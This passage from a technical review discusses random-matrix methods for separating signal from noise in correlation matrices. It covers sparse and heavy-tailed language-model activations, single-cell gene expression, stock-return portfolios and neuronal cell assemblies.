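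Li and colleagues count these collisions. An activation dominates its neuron's variance if it exceeds about √T standard deviations, or 63 for 4,000 samples. If such an activation has probability p, the expected number of collisions among k neurons is T × (the number of possible groups of k neurons) × pᵏ. If the tail falls as 1/t^α and N grows in proportion to T, this number is proportional to T^(1 + k − kα/2). It therefore grows without limit if α is below 2 + 2/k, which is 3 for pairs.

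A collision of k neurons has the same effect as a real pattern with a population eigenvalue of k, so it appears at k(1 + q/(k − 1)). With q = 0.25, the detection threshold is 1.5, so a collision of two neurons is enough to produce an outlier, at 2.5. When q is between 1 and 4, the bulk is wide enough to hide pairs, so an outlier takes at least three neurons. The tail then only has to fall faster than 1/t^(8/3) to prevent such outliers.

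Collisions also distort the small eigenvalues. Two neurons whose variance comes from the same sample are almost copies of each other, so one combination of them barely varies. For q below 1 and tails heavier than 1/t³, the smallest eigenvalue converges to zero, which ruins any calculation that inverts the matrix.

These conditions are hard to apply to an actual recording because they describe a fixed distribution as N and T grow without limit. A neuron that fires with a fixed probability, however small, has finite moments of every order, so its edge will eventually be correct. In a finite data set, the number of times each neuron fired matters more. For tables that consist mostly of zeros, Dumitriu and Zhu (2022), in *Extreme singular values of inhomogeneous sparse random rectangular matrices*, show that no outliers remain if the expected number of nonzero entries per row grows faster than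 the logarithm of the table's size. For symmetric matrices, Tikhomirov and Youssef (2019), in *Outliers in spectrum of sparse Wigner matrices*, find the exact threshold, which is about 2.6 times the natural logarithm of the size, or about 21 nonzero entries per row for a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix. Neither result covers standardised neurons, so this number is a rough guide and not a safe minimum.

### Three kinds of extreme activation

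Many artificial neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so a neuron that responds to something rare outputs zero on most tokens. If it fires with equal strength on a small fraction f of tokens, its standardised activation there is about 1/√f and its fourth moment is about 1/f. For a neuron that fires on one token in 1,000, the fourth moment is about 1,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

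Language models also tend to have a few dimensions with much larger activations than the rest. Standardisation brings a dimension that is always large to the common scale, but a dimension that is large only occasionally causes problems. Suppose a neuron's ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1, but one of its 4,000 activations is 1,000. Its variance rises to about 251, with 99.6% of it due to that one activation. Standardisation then makes the neuron's ordinary activity about 16 times smaller, along with its correlations with neurons that share that activity, so it behaves much like a neuron that fired once.

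Some tokens, often including the first in a text, have activation vectors that are much longer than usual. Standardising each neuron does not correct this, because it does not equalise lengths across samples. Exchanging the roles of neurons and samples in the detection threshold shows that one sample produces an outlier if its squared length is more than 1 + 1/√q times the average. With q = 0.25 this is three times the average, so a single token whose vector is twice the usual length would produce an outlier, with an eigenvalue of 2.33. Vectors three and ten times the usual length would produce eigenvalues of 3.4 and about 25.

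### A thousand neurons that each fire once

Suppose that each of 1,000 independent neurons fires on exactly one of 4,000 samples, chosen at random. The neurons form about 166 million triples, and the probability that all three neurons in a given triple fire on the same sample is 1/4,000². On average, about 10 triples therefore fire together by chance.

Neurons that fire on the same sample have a correlation of 1, and all other pairs have a correlation of almost exactly 0. A group of k neurons that fire on the same sample therefore has an eigenvalue of k, and the spectrum consists of whole numbers.

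| Eigenvalue | Expected number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | Redundant copies within the groups below |
| 1 | 779 | Neurons that fire alone |
| 2 | 97 | Pairs |
| 3 | 8 | Triples |
| 4 | 0.5 | Groups of four, each of which contains four of the 10 triples |

The eigenvalues of 3 are far above the edge of 2.25. The Tracy–Widom test would give each of them a p-value of practically zero.

An analyst who plotted this spectrum would notice that it looks nothing like the Marchenko–Pastur law. The error is harder to see when only some neurons fire rarely. If 100 of the neurons fire once and the other 900 have bell-shaped activity, the bulk looks as the law predicts. But on average about 1.2 pairs of the rarely firing neurons fire in the same sample, and at least one such pair occurs in 71% of recordings. Each pair produces an eigenvalue of about 2.45, because the other neurons add noise to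 the shared sample.

Shuffling each neuron's samples gives a correct edge for rare neurons, because the shuffled neurons fire together as often as the original ones. In the example where every neuron fires once, the shuffled edge would be 4. Shuffling does not correct for long tokens, because it scatters a token's large activations over many samples. The shuffled edge therefore stays near 2.25, and the original eigenvalue looks like evidence of a real correlation. Neurons that are extreme on the same tokens are dependent, but if the signs of their activations are random, their correlation in the population is zero.

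### Finding the neurons and samples behind an outlier

False outliers usually depend on a few neurons, a single sample, or both. An eigenvector with most of its weight on a few neurons is localised. The usual measure of localisation is the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. It is 1/k for an eigenvector with equal weight on k neurons and about 3/N for pure noise. A similar check on the samples is to compute the eigenvector's strength on each one and find the largest share of the variance in strength that comes from any single sample.

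| Pattern in the running example | Inverse participation ratio | Largest share from one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.003 | about 0.3% |
| Broad group of 100 neurons | 0.005 | about 0.3% |
| Five neurons with strong, real correlations | 0.1 to 0.2 | about 0.3% |
| Three neurons that each fire once, on the same sample | 0.33 | almost 100% |
| One token with a vector three times the usual length | 0.003 | 63% |

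Checking whether an eigenvector is concentrated on a few neurons catches the false outlier from the three-neuron coincidence, but it would also cast doubt on a small real group. It misses the false outlier from the long token, because that eigenvector has weight on every neuron. Checking the share from one sample identifies both false outliers without flagging the real group. An analyst can confirm the diagnosis by deleting the suspect sample and recomputing the spectrum. Removing that one sample in 4,000 eliminates a false outlier of this kind but hardly changes a real pattern.

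### Single-cell gene expression as a test case

Single-cell RNA sequencing is the closest field in which researchers have tested random-matrix methods on such data. It counts the messenger RNA molecules from each gene in each cell, producing a table in which more than 90% of the entries can be zero. Genes correspond to neurons and cells to samples. Unlike tokens, cells have no order in time, so these data show the effects of sparsity without those of autocorrelation.

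Aparicio, Bordyuh and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-universality in single-cell sequencing data*, found that the Marchenko–Pastur law described about 95% of the eigenvalues in each data set they examined. To learn how many of the other 5% came from sparsity, they shuffled each gene's values across cells. In one shuffled table, which covered 6,573 human blood cells and was 95% zeros, the bulk of the eigenvalues still appeared to follow the law, but some exceeded the Tracy–Widom range and had localised eigenvectors. They attributed about 3% of all eigenvalues to sparsity and the remaining 2% to biology.

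The Randomly method first removes the genes that cause the sparsity artefacts. It then uses the Marchenko–Pastur law to identify which patterns are noise, and tests how much each gene contributes to the remaining patterns. In a simulation with six cell populations, it found six components.

Crowley, Cambuli and colleagues (2020), in *A single-cell atlas of the mouse and human prostate*, applied Randomly to 5,288 mouse cells. They describe the same three-part division, with 95% or more of a data set compatible with a random matrix. They found five populations of luminal cells, which line the gland's ducts, and confirmed their locations by staining tissue with antibodies. The staining is stronger evidence that these populations exist than that the denoising works, since other methods might have found the same cells.

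The 95% is a share of the eigenvalues, not of the variance or the information. Any data set with a few strong patterns among thousands of variables would give a high percentage. In the running example, the broad group of 100 neurons accounts for one of the 1,000 eigenvalues, so the other 99.9% are compatible with noise.

### When preprocessing creates the outliers

Later work traced many false signals to the way biologists prepare the data. Conventional log normalisation divides each cell's counts by the cell's total, takes logarithms and standardises each gene. In *scLENS*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) applied it to pure noise for 2,000 simulated cells and found no signals, even after adding 8,000 sparse genes. When they then halved the counts of 400 cells in the dense part of the table, as if the sequencing had captured less of their RNA, about 400 eigenvalues exceeded the Tracy–Widom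 threshold.

The cause was the same as for long tokens. Standardising a gene that is mostly zeros greatly magnifies its few nonzero values, especially in cells with low totals, so the vectors of those 400 cells became much longer than the rest. Kim and colleagues removed the false signals by adding L2 normalisation, which divides each cell's vector by its length.

In a real data set with three clusters of cells, this step reduced the number of signals from 33 to 6. Kim and colleagues then tested whether each signal persisted after a small disturbance. They added a random table of zeros and ones, usually at least 97% zeros, to the counts and looked in the result for the eigenvector most similar to the original. They repeated this ten times and kept a signal if its unsquared overlap averaged above 0.5. The three signals that passed separated the three clusters. In a harder mixture of blood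 cells, L2 normalisation reduced the number of signals from 84 to 42, and the disturbance test reduced it to 13.

Kim and colleagues, who developed scLENS, compared it with 11 other packages, which they ran at default settings. On 39 data sets with known cell types, 16 of them real, scLENS had the best average scores for separating the types. It also came first on 19 further data sets in a test of whether cells kept the same nearest neighbours after the researchers discarded most of the counts. Its advantage was small when the positions of the zeros were enough to identify the cell types.

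Two other automatic methods, Randomly and parallel analysis, did worse on the simulated T-cell data than packages that always keep 50 patterns, and Randomly scored below average overall. A threshold from random-matrix theory evidently did not make up for unsuitable preprocessing.

Mircea, Hochane and colleagues (2022), in *Phiclust*, use a similar remedy. They assess whether a cluster of cells contains further subtypes by estimating the squared overlap between its strongest pattern and the true one. After normalising and taking logarithms, they standardise the table by gene and then by cell. They found that among clusters of more than 50 cells, only one had a bulk that deviated from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and only marginally.

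Standardising by cell also removes what Mircea and colleagues call the "transcriptome mode", an expression trend that all cells share and that doesn't help tell cell types apart. In neural data, the same step would subtract each sample's average over all neurons. This would remove most of any signal that raises and lowers the activity of the whole population together, such as the arousal signal in the earlier example.

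### Rescaling rows and columns together

Biwhitening looks for one factor per row and one per column that make the average noise variance equal to one in every row and every column. Landa, Zhang and Kluger (2021), in *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix*, developed it for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Each count is then an unbiased estimate of its own noise variance, and the method takes three steps:

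1. Multiply the rows by factors that give them the required sums, do the same for the columns, and repeat until both sets of sums are correct.
2. Multiply the original table by the square roots of these factors.
3. Keep the patterns whose eigenvalues exceed the ordinary upper edge.

Landa and colleagues proved that, after biwhitening, the noise eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and the largest converges to the law's upper edge. In simulations with 20 real patterns, they compared biwhitening with four other methods, three of them versions of parallel analysis. All the methods worked when the noise was fairly even. Only biwhitening reliably found 20 patterns both when the noise was very uneven and when one pattern was much stronger than the others.

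The proof requires expected counts that are bounded away from zero and do not differ too widely. If the factors are estimated from the data, the expected counts must also grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the table's size. The method worked in simulations under weaker conditions, but it can have no solution when the data are extremely sparse. In the example of 1,000 neurons that fire once, about 3,115 of the 4,000 samples contain no activity, and no factor can raise a column of zeros to the required sum.

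Biwhitening also requires knowing how the variance depends on the mean. In *Principled PCA separates signal from noise in omics count data*, Stanley, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume a quadratic relation and choose its coefficients so that the spectrum fits the Marchenko–Pastur law as closely as possible. They applied this version to 123 data sets of seven kinds, including calcium imaging. In one kind of sequencing data, the coefficients implied a variance almost twice what they expected, which they traced to a protocol that counted most molecules twice. But because the coefficients are chosen to produce a good fit, the fit is weaker evidence that the bulk is noise.

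*Random Matrix Theory-guided sparse PCA for single-cell RNA-seq data* (Chardès, 2025) estimates variances from the rows and columns of the data, so it doesn't need a mean–variance relation. On data from seven sequencing technologies, this produced spectra closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law than the scaling steps of Phiclust and scLENS, which performed identically to each other. The tests used only the 2,500 most variable genes, so they provide little evidence about rarely expressed genes.

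A better fit did not always lead to more useful patterns. When Chardès used the patterns to classify cell types, methods that biwhitened the raw counts did worse than ordinary principal component analysis of log-normalised data, and biwhitening the log-normalised data did better than either.

### Ranks, weights and dropped neurons

Another approach replaces the Pearson correlation with a measure less sensitive to extreme values. *Kendall Correlation Coefficients for Portfolio Optimization* (Espana, LeCoz and Smerlak, 2024) compares three such measures. Winsorising caps extreme values before computing the ordinary correlation. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of values. Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of samples and counts how often the two variables change in the same direction.

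Ranks work well for a neuron that is usually active and occasionally has an enormous activation, because an activation of 1,000 becomes the highest rank. They also limit the effect of tokens with long vectors. A standardised rank never exceeds 1.73, so the squared length of a token's vector is at most three times the average, which for q = 0.25 is exactly the threshold for an outlier. However, ranks discard how strongly a neuron fires, and strong activations may be the most meaningful ones.

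Converting activations to ranks does not help when a neuron fires only once. Its 3,999 zeros are tied, so its ranks still take only two distinct values, and two such neurons whose activations coincide still have a correlation of 1. Winsorising at the 99th percentile would set the neuron's only activation to zero.

Another drawback of Kendall's correlation is that its eigenvalues are not the variances of patterns, so the analyst cannot compare them directly with the usual edge. For a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, the formula r = sin(πτ/2) converts a Kendall correlation τ into a Pearson correlation. Espana and colleagues rejected this conversion because it produced negative eigenvalues, which a correlation matrix cannot have.

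Robust covariance estimators reduce the weight of samples with long vectors. The simplest version is L2 normalisation, which scales every sample to the same length. More elaborate ones, such as Tyler's estimator, measure length relative to the current estimate of the matrix and repeat the weighting until the estimate converges. Tyler's estimator needs more samples than neurons, which rules it out for short documents and rare contexts. Giving every sample the same length can also create false patterns in sparse data. In the example of neurons that fire once, standardisation turns every silent sample into the same vector of small negative numbers. L2 normalisation would scale all 3,115 of these vectors up to the common length, producing a false pattern with an eigenvalue of about 780. Kim and colleagues avoid nearly empty samples by first discarding cells with fewer than 200 active genes.

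They also drop genes that are active in fewer than 15 cells. Dropping neurons that rarely fire is the simplest fix for chance coincidences, but it may discard the neurons that respond to the most specific concepts. A better test for these neurons is to count the samples on which two of them fire together. Suppose that each of the 1,000 neurons fires on 10 of the 4,000 samples. Only about one recording in 500 would contain, by chance, even one pair among the 499,500 with four or more shared firings, so four shared firings are strong evidence of a real correlation. The analyst can test rarely firing neurons in pairs and use the spectrum for the others.

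### Which repairs suit activations

The repairs address different problems, so an analyst may need more than one.

| Repair | Rare neurons | Occasional huge activations | Long tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from shuffled samples | Yes, but the higher edge hides weak patterns | Yes, with the same cost | No |
| Spearman's correlation | No | Yes | Mostly |
| L2 normalisation | No | Partly | Yes |
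| Biwhitening | No, and it may have no solution | Partly | Yes |
| Dropping rare neurons | Yes | No | No |
| Deleting the most influential sample | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there are only a few |

Ranking, dropping rare neurons and deleting influential samples require no model of how the data were generated, so they can be applied directly to activations. L2 normalisation is also a natural choice for language models, many of which already rescale each token's vector before passing it to the next layer.

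Biwhitening is less certain to work. The versions for counts suit spike recordings, but the activations of an artificial network are not counts and have no known relation between mean and variance. Chardès's version doesn't need such a relation, but it assumes that each entry's noise variance is the product of one factor for the row and one for the column. Two neurons would violate this assumption if one varied only on computer code and the other only on medical text.

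None of these single-cell studies tested its method on artificial networks, where neighbouring samples also resemble each other. Ten consecutive tokens on which a rare neuron fires are little more than one independent event, so any minimum number of firings should be set in separate documents instead of tokens. The coincidence test needs the same change, since two unrelated neurons that each fire throughout one passage would share many firings if their passages happened to overlap.

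## The record in finance

Finance has used these methods the longest and has a regular way to check them. Stocks correspond to neurons, and a stock's return (its proportional price change over a day or a shorter interval) corresponds to an activation. Returns have heavy tails, and volatile days cluster together. But successive returns of the same stock are almost uncorrelated, so T overstates the effective sample size much less than it does for slow neurons.

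### The first two studies

Laloux and colleagues analysed the daily returns of 406 stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over 1,309 trading days from 1991 to 1996. With q = 0.31, the uncorrected upper edge is 2.42. Their fitted noise variance of 0.74 lowered the edge to about 1.79, and 94% of the eigenvalues then lay in the bulk.

The other 6% of patterns, about 24, accounted for 26% of the variance. The largest alone accounted for about 15%, so the rest must have had an average eigenvalue of about 2. Most of them therefore lay between the fitted edge and the uncorrected edge, so the number of patterns that clipping would keep depended heavily on the fit. Laloux and colleagues had separate evidence that the bulk was mostly noise. The weights in a pure-noise eigenvector follow a bell curve, and the weights in five eigenvectors from well inside the bulk followed the same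 curve, with no adjustable parameters.

Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (1999), in *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series*, studied half-hourly returns of the 1,000 largest American stocks from 1994 and 1995. They had about 6.4 times as many time points as stocks, which puts the upper edge of the predicted band at 1.94. Most eigenvalues again fell within the band, but the largest was about 50.

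In both studies, the top eigenvector represented the market as a whole, with roughly equal weights on all the stocks. Plerou and colleagues found that some of the other outliers had inverse participation ratios four to five times the noise level, which they took to indicate groups of about 50 companies. Each group usually belongs to one sector of the economy, and *A New Method to Estimate the Noise in Financial Correlation Matrices* describes a noise-reduction method that relies on this match. But *Systematic analysis of group identification in stock markets* reports that the sample eigenvectors generally mix the patterns of different groups, so an outlier need not correspond to a single sector. Two groups of neurons with similar eigenvalues could be mixed in the same way.

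Plerou and colleagues also found eigenvectors concentrated on a few companies at the bottom of the spectrum, with eigenvalues of about 0.25. They concluded that these companies were uncorrelated. Strongly correlated pairs are a more likely explanation, because a pair with correlation r has an eigenvalue of 1 − r, which is small when r is large. Espana and colleagues give the extreme example of a stock that trades in both the United States and Canada, whose two versions have a correlation above 0.98. Clipping would raise such a pair's small eigenvalue to the bulk average and erase much of a real correlation.

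### Scoring past correlations on later returns

Investors need correlations to spread risk, because a portfolio is safer if its stocks don't all fall together. In Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, the least risky way to reach a target gain is to hold stocks in proportion to

w = C⁻¹g / (gᵀC⁻¹g)

where g lists the gain the investor expects from each stock and C is the covariance matrix. The investor estimates C from past returns, buys the portfolio, and later measures how much its value varied.

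This is a fair test of a cleaning method because the estimate doesn't use the later returns, and computing the score doesn't require the true matrix. It is also demanding because the formula inverts the matrix and so favours combinations of stocks that varied little in the past, some of them only by chance. Bun and colleagues show that, for a wide class of data, using the raw matrix gives a variance 1/(1 − q) times the lowest achievable, or twice the lowest when q = 0.5.

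They ran the test on 500 heavily traded stocks in each of three regions: the United States (1966–2012), Japan (1993–2016) and Europe (1996–2016). They estimated each matrix from 1,000 days, measured the portfolio's risk over the next 60 days, and repeated this through the whole period. To keep turbulent days from dominating, they first scaled each day's vector of returns to the same length (L2 normalisation).

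The table shows two of the four portfolios. The minimum-variance portfolio assumes the same gain for every stock, and the mean-reversion portfolio assumes that each stock will reverse its last daily move. Each figure is an annualised volatility in percent, which is the standard deviation of the portfolio's later returns scaled to a year.

| Matrix | Minimum variance, US | Japan | Europe | Mean reversion, US | Japan | Europe |
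|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 11.6 | 32.3 | 14.6 | 9.75 | 15.4 | 9.65 |
| All correlations set to zero | 15.0 | 31.6 | 20.1 | 17.7 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Clipping | 10.6 | 30.4 | 13.6 | 8.11 | 11.3 | 9.35 |
| Linear shrinkage | 10.5 | 29.5 | 13.2 | 8.13 | 11.3 | 9.26 |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | 10.4 | 30.0 | 13.2 | 7.97 | 11.2 | 7.85 |

Clipping and both kinds of shrinkage beat the raw matrix in all twelve combinations of portfolio and region. When the expected gains were random numbers, even ignoring correlations was safer than using the raw correlations.

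The choice among the three methods mattered less. For the minimum-variance portfolio, clipping reduced risk by 6% to 9% and nonlinear shrinkage by 7% to 10%. Linear shrinkage did about as well as clipping, although it was almost useless for the group of 100 neurons. Even slight linear shrinkage moves the smallest eigenvalues away from zero, which helps a great deal before inverting the matrix.

Nonlinear shrinkage had the lowest risk, or tied for it, in eleven of the twelve combinations. Its largest advantage over clipping in the table, 16% for mean reversion in Europe, is hard to interpret because the two methods had nearly equal volatilities, 10.0 and 10.1, when the test used 300 European stocks instead of 500.

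### The Kendall test

Espana and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from 2000 to 2024. Their study is not fully independent, since it lists an affiliation with Capital Fund Management, the investment firm where Bun, Bouchaud and Potters work. They also tested Kendall's correlation, both by using the Kendall matrix unchanged and by taking only its eigenvectors and estimating the variance along each one by cross-validation.

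The table shows the volatility of the minimum-variance portfolio as a percentage of its volatility with clipping. With 500 stocks, q is 0.5 for 1,000 days and 2 for 250 days.

| Matrix | 1,000 days, North America | Asia-Pacific | Europe | 250 days, North America | Asia-Pacific | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nonlinear shrinkage, by formula | 103 | 100 | 101 | 167 | 227 | 211 |
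| Nonlinear shrinkage, by cross-validation | 103 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 99 | 101 |
| Kendall | 88 | 94 | 93 | 86 | 98 | 90 |
| Kendall eigenvectors with cross-validation | 88 | 96 | 93 | 84 | 94 | 90 |

Clipping did at least as well as nonlinear shrinkage in most of these comparisons, so the small advantage that Bun and colleagues found for nonlinear shrinkage does not seem robust. The formula failed with 250 days because this version does not correct the zero eigenvalues that appear when there are more stocks than samples.

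Replacing Pearson's correlation with Kendall's made a bigger difference than changing how the eigenvalues were cleaned. Kendall's correlation gives large and small moves the same weight, so a few extreme days cannot dominate the eigenvectors. In simulations with heavy-tailed returns, Espana and colleagues found that its eigenvectors were closer to the true ones than Pearson's were. Clipping and shrinkage cannot provide this improvement.

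The advantage did not hold in every case. With 1,000 days of data, the plain Kendall matrix did slightly worse than clipping for random expected gains in the Asia-Pacific region. The advantage also faded with more data, at a q of about 0.2 for American stocks and 0.4 elsewhere.

### The dispute over the bulk

Laloux and colleagues concluded that less than 6% of the eigenvectors appeared to carry information. Kwapień, Drożdż and Oświęcimka challenged this most directly in *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure noise*, where they tested what happens to the bulk as samples are added.

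They used 100 large American companies and five-minute returns from December 1997 to December 1999. This gave them about 40,000 samples, or 406 per stock, compared with about three per stock in the study by Laloux and colleagues. They removed the two strongest patterns by regression and counted the eigenvalues inside the Marchenko–Pastur band. They then cut the same data into shorter windows, repeated the steps in each, and averaged the spectra.

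| Samples per stock | Predicted noise band | Eigenvalues inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 to 2.49 | 89% |
| 406 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 49% |

If the remaining correlations were pure noise, the eigenvalues would move closer to one as the band narrowed, and nearly all would stay inside it. Instead, about half ended up outside. Kwapień and colleagues concluded that the bulk contained weak but real correlations that short samples had hidden.

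The theory of the detection threshold allows for this. With three samples per stock, a pattern needs a population eigenvalue of about 1.58 to produce an outlier, but with 406 it needs only 1.05. However, some eigenvalues outside the band may not reflect real correlations, because turbulent periods affect many stocks at once and give some samples much longer vectors than others, which also widens the spectrum.

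In *The fine structure of spectral properties for random correlation matrices*, Livan, Alfarano and Scalas (2011) examined 396 S&P 500 stocks over 3,400 days and 243 British stocks over 1,423 days. The Marchenko–Pastur law described the bulk very poorly when they set q to N/T and the noise variance to one. It fitted reasonably well only when they adjusted both numbers. Removing the market's variance justifies a lower noise variance but does not explain why q should change.

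They then showed that real correlations can produce a bulk that looks like noise. In their model, each stock's return combines a signal from the whole market, a signal from its own group, and private noise. A group of n stocks with almost identical returns has one eigenvalue near n and n − 1 eigenvalues near zero, while the eigenvalues from stocks outside the groups form a separate band. As the group signals weaken, the two bands move together and can merge. A Marchenko–Pastur curve with adjusted parameters may fit the merged band well, so a good fit is poor evidence that the bulk is noise.

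When Livan and colleagues filtered the real data to bring out groups of stocks, they found that the bulk was made up of smaller overlapping structures. *Hidden Noise Structure and Random Matrix Models of Stock Correlations* (2009) similarly describes a noise band with several sub-bands that do not fully mix.

Later work by proponents of random-matrix methods largely accommodates these findings. Bun and colleagues say that the bulk agrees with pure noise only "to a first approximation", and nonlinear shrinkage does not require it to be noise. They measured how much returns varied along each sample eigenvector over the 60 days after each training period. The average closely followed the shrinkage formula, although the best match required setting q about 10% above N/T in Europe and 20% above in Japan.

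The portfolio results suggest that the dispute matters little in practice at these sample sizes. Clipping discards all the correlations in the bulk, yet its minimum-variance portfolios were at most about 3% riskier than those from nonlinear shrinkage. The bulk probably contains real correlations, but these methods can't gain much from them with only 1,000 days of returns.

### When the correlations themselves change

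Collecting more days of data is difficult because correlations change over time. Reaching q = 0.25 with 500 stocks takes 2,000 trading days, or about eight years. *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* reports a higher average correlation in 1996–97 than in 1994–95, and the highest in the period that includes the crash of October 1987. The market pattern accounted for about 15% of the variance in the data of Laloux and colleagues, but 38% in Akama's data on 429 S&P 500 stocks between 2012 and 2021.

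Recent data show the same instability. Girnyk (2026), in *Correlation Structures and Regime Shifts in Nordic Stock Markets*, followed Swedish, Danish and Finnish stocks from 2006 to September 2025. The largest eigenvalue rose sharply in crises, while the second largest fell. Part of that fall is arithmetic, since the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix have a fixed sum. Girnyk used these shifts to adjust a portfolio that also relied on a cleaned matrix, and reports better protection against losses in crises and competitive results in calm periods.

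The strongest patterns, which clipping keeps, seem to be the least stable. Bun and colleagues compared the eigenvectors of 300 stocks from 2004–2008 with those from 2008–2013. In the bulk, the two sets overlapped about as much as sampling noise alone would predict. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues did not fit this prediction, and the market pattern fitted worst, presumably because these patterns had really changed.

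Bongiorno, Challet and Loeper (2023), in *Filtering time-dependent covariance matrices using time-independent eigenvalues*, developed a method for changing correlations:

1. Choose a random date between 1995 and 2005 and 100 random American stocks, and compute the eigenvectors from the days before that date.
2. Measure the variance along each eigenvector over the following year.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and average the variances for the first eigenvector, for the second, and so on.
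4. To clean a new matrix, keep its eigenvectors and replace its eigenvalues with these fixed averages.

The method does not use the new matrix's own eigenvalues. Even so, on data from 2006 to 2018, its estimates had a smaller squared distance from the later matrix than those from nonlinear shrinkage, and its portfolios had lower risk.

To test whether changing correlations explained this, Bongiorno and colleagues randomly mixed the days of each training period with those of its test period. This keeps the sampling noise but removes any difference between past and future. Nonlinear shrinkage then came closer than the fixed eigenvalues to the test-period matrix. The fixed eigenvalues still gave safer portfolios when the training period was short, so changing correlations do not fully explain that advantage.

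Mixing the days also changed how much past data worked best. The fixed eigenvalues had done best with about 180 days of training data on one measure, the information lost by using the estimate in place of the later matrix. After the days were mixed, more training data always helped. Ordinary cross-validation misses this problem because it trains on days both before and after most of the held-out ones, which makes the eigenvectors look more stable than they are.

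Bongiorno and Challet (2021), in *Non-linear shrinkage of the price return covariance matrix is far from optimal*, argue that nonlinear shrinkage also minimises the wrong quantity for portfolios when correlations change. The 2023 results support them. With fewer than about 270 training days, the fixed eigenvalues gave lower-risk portfolios than the oracle eigenvalues, even though Bongiorno and colleagues computed the oracle eigenvalues from the later returns and these had the smallest squared error.

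These results show that the ranking of two good cleaning methods can reverse when correlations change over time. Every method compared already removed much of the sampling noise, so the results don't establish that these changes matter more than that noise.

### What carries over to neurons

An analyst can score a cleaned matrix by how well it predicts the variance of patterns in new samples, such as unseen documents or a later part of a recording, which serve the same purpose as later returns in finance. But portfolio risk depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues, so finance rankings of cleaning methods are most relevant to tasks that also invert the matrix, such as predicting one neuron's activity from the others. They are less relevant to finding groups of neurons, which depends on the outliers and their weights.

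The bigger difference is that investors cannot go back and record more data from a past period such as the 1990s. They can divide the same period into shorter intervals, but this helps only up to a point because correlations weaken. Kwapień and colleagues reported that the market eigenvalue at five-minute intervals was only about two-thirds of its level at longer intervals. Narrow time bins in a brain recording could weaken correlations in the same way.

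An analyst can usually collect more samples from a language model by running it on more text, and the old samples do not go out of date because the model's weights stay fixed after training. The analyst can therefore repeat Kwapień and colleagues' test by adding documents and checking whether eigenvalues leave the predicted band.

Correlations between a language model's neurons can change with the text, much as correlations in finance change with the market. Two neurons that are correlated on news articles may not be correlated on computer code, and adding more articles won't reveal this, so the test documents should resemble the text the result will be used on. Brain recordings are more like financial data, because recording time is limited and the animal's state can change within a session.

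## The record in brain recordings and medical imaging

Neuroscientists have used the random-matrix edge since about 2010 to look for groups of neurons that fire together, and MRI researchers use it to remove scanner noise from images. The method has a better record in MRI, largely because researchers can measure a scanner's noise separately from the signal.

### Cell assemblies

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain processes information with cell assemblies, groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together. In Hebb's theory, firing together strengthens the connections among these neurons until activity in a few can activate the rest. To test the theory, researchers have to record many neurons at once and find groups that fire together more often than expected by chance.

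Most early methods estimated chance by shuffling the recording. Adrien Peyrache and colleagues (2010) used the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law instead, which takes far less computation. Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, describe the procedure. The analyst divides the recording into short time bins, counts each neuron's spikes in each bin, and treats each eigenvalue of the resulting correlation matrix that exceeds the upper edge as a sign of an assembly. The matching eigenvector shows when the assembly is active. The strength of a pattern with weights uᵢ in time bin t is

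Rₜ = Σ uᵢuⱼyᵢₜyⱼₜ

where the sum runs over all pairs of different neurons. Leaving out the terms with i = j prevents a single very active neuron from raising the strength on its own.

The bin width determines what counts as firing together. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues consider widths of up to 30 milliseconds suitable, because a cortical neuron adds up its inputs over about 10 to 30 milliseconds. The method does not detect neurons that fire in a fixed sequence spread over several bins.

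Peyrache and colleagues found patterns in the prefrontal cortex while animals learned a task, then looked for the same patterns during sleep. In sleep after the task, but not before it, the patterns recurred mainly during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus. This is stronger evidence for the assemblies than the random-matrix edge alone provides, because the sleep recordings were not used to choose the patterns.

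### Counting assemblies in simulated recordings

Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues tested whether the number of outlier eigenvalues equals the number of assemblies. They simulated 40 neurons over 8,000 bins, with each neuron averaging one spike per bin, and added one to ten assemblies of four neurons each. Each assembly's neurons fired more in 40 of the bins (0.5%).

The number of outliers matched the number of assemblies when the members fired at least five spikes in each active bin. With weaker firing, there were fewer outliers than assemblies. The theory of the detection threshold predicts about the same limit. With q = 0.005, the threshold is 1.07 and the upper edge is 1.15. The table shows the eigenvalues expected if spike counts vary as randomly in active bins as in other bins.

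| Average spikes in an active bin | Population eigenvalue (threshold 1.07) | Sample eigenvalue (edge 1.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.06 | no outlier |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

At four spikes, the expected eigenvalue is so close to the edge that sampling error would hide some of the assemblies. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues also found that longer recordings and more frequent activations made weaker firing detectable, as the theory predicts.

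They also used the band's lower edge to help count the neurons in an assembly. In simulations with one assembly of 4, 8 or 12 neurons, the total number of eigenvalues above and below the band equalled the number of neurons in the assembly. The correlation matrix of m neurons with the same pairwise correlation ρ has one large eigenvalue and m − 1 small ones, each equal to 1 − ρ. The small eigenvalues leave the band only if ρ exceeds √q, regardless of m. This explains why the firing rate needed for a correct count hardly depended on the assembly's size. It also means the count works only in long recordings of few neurons. The correlation ρ must exceed 0.07 with 200 bins per neuron and 0.5 with four.

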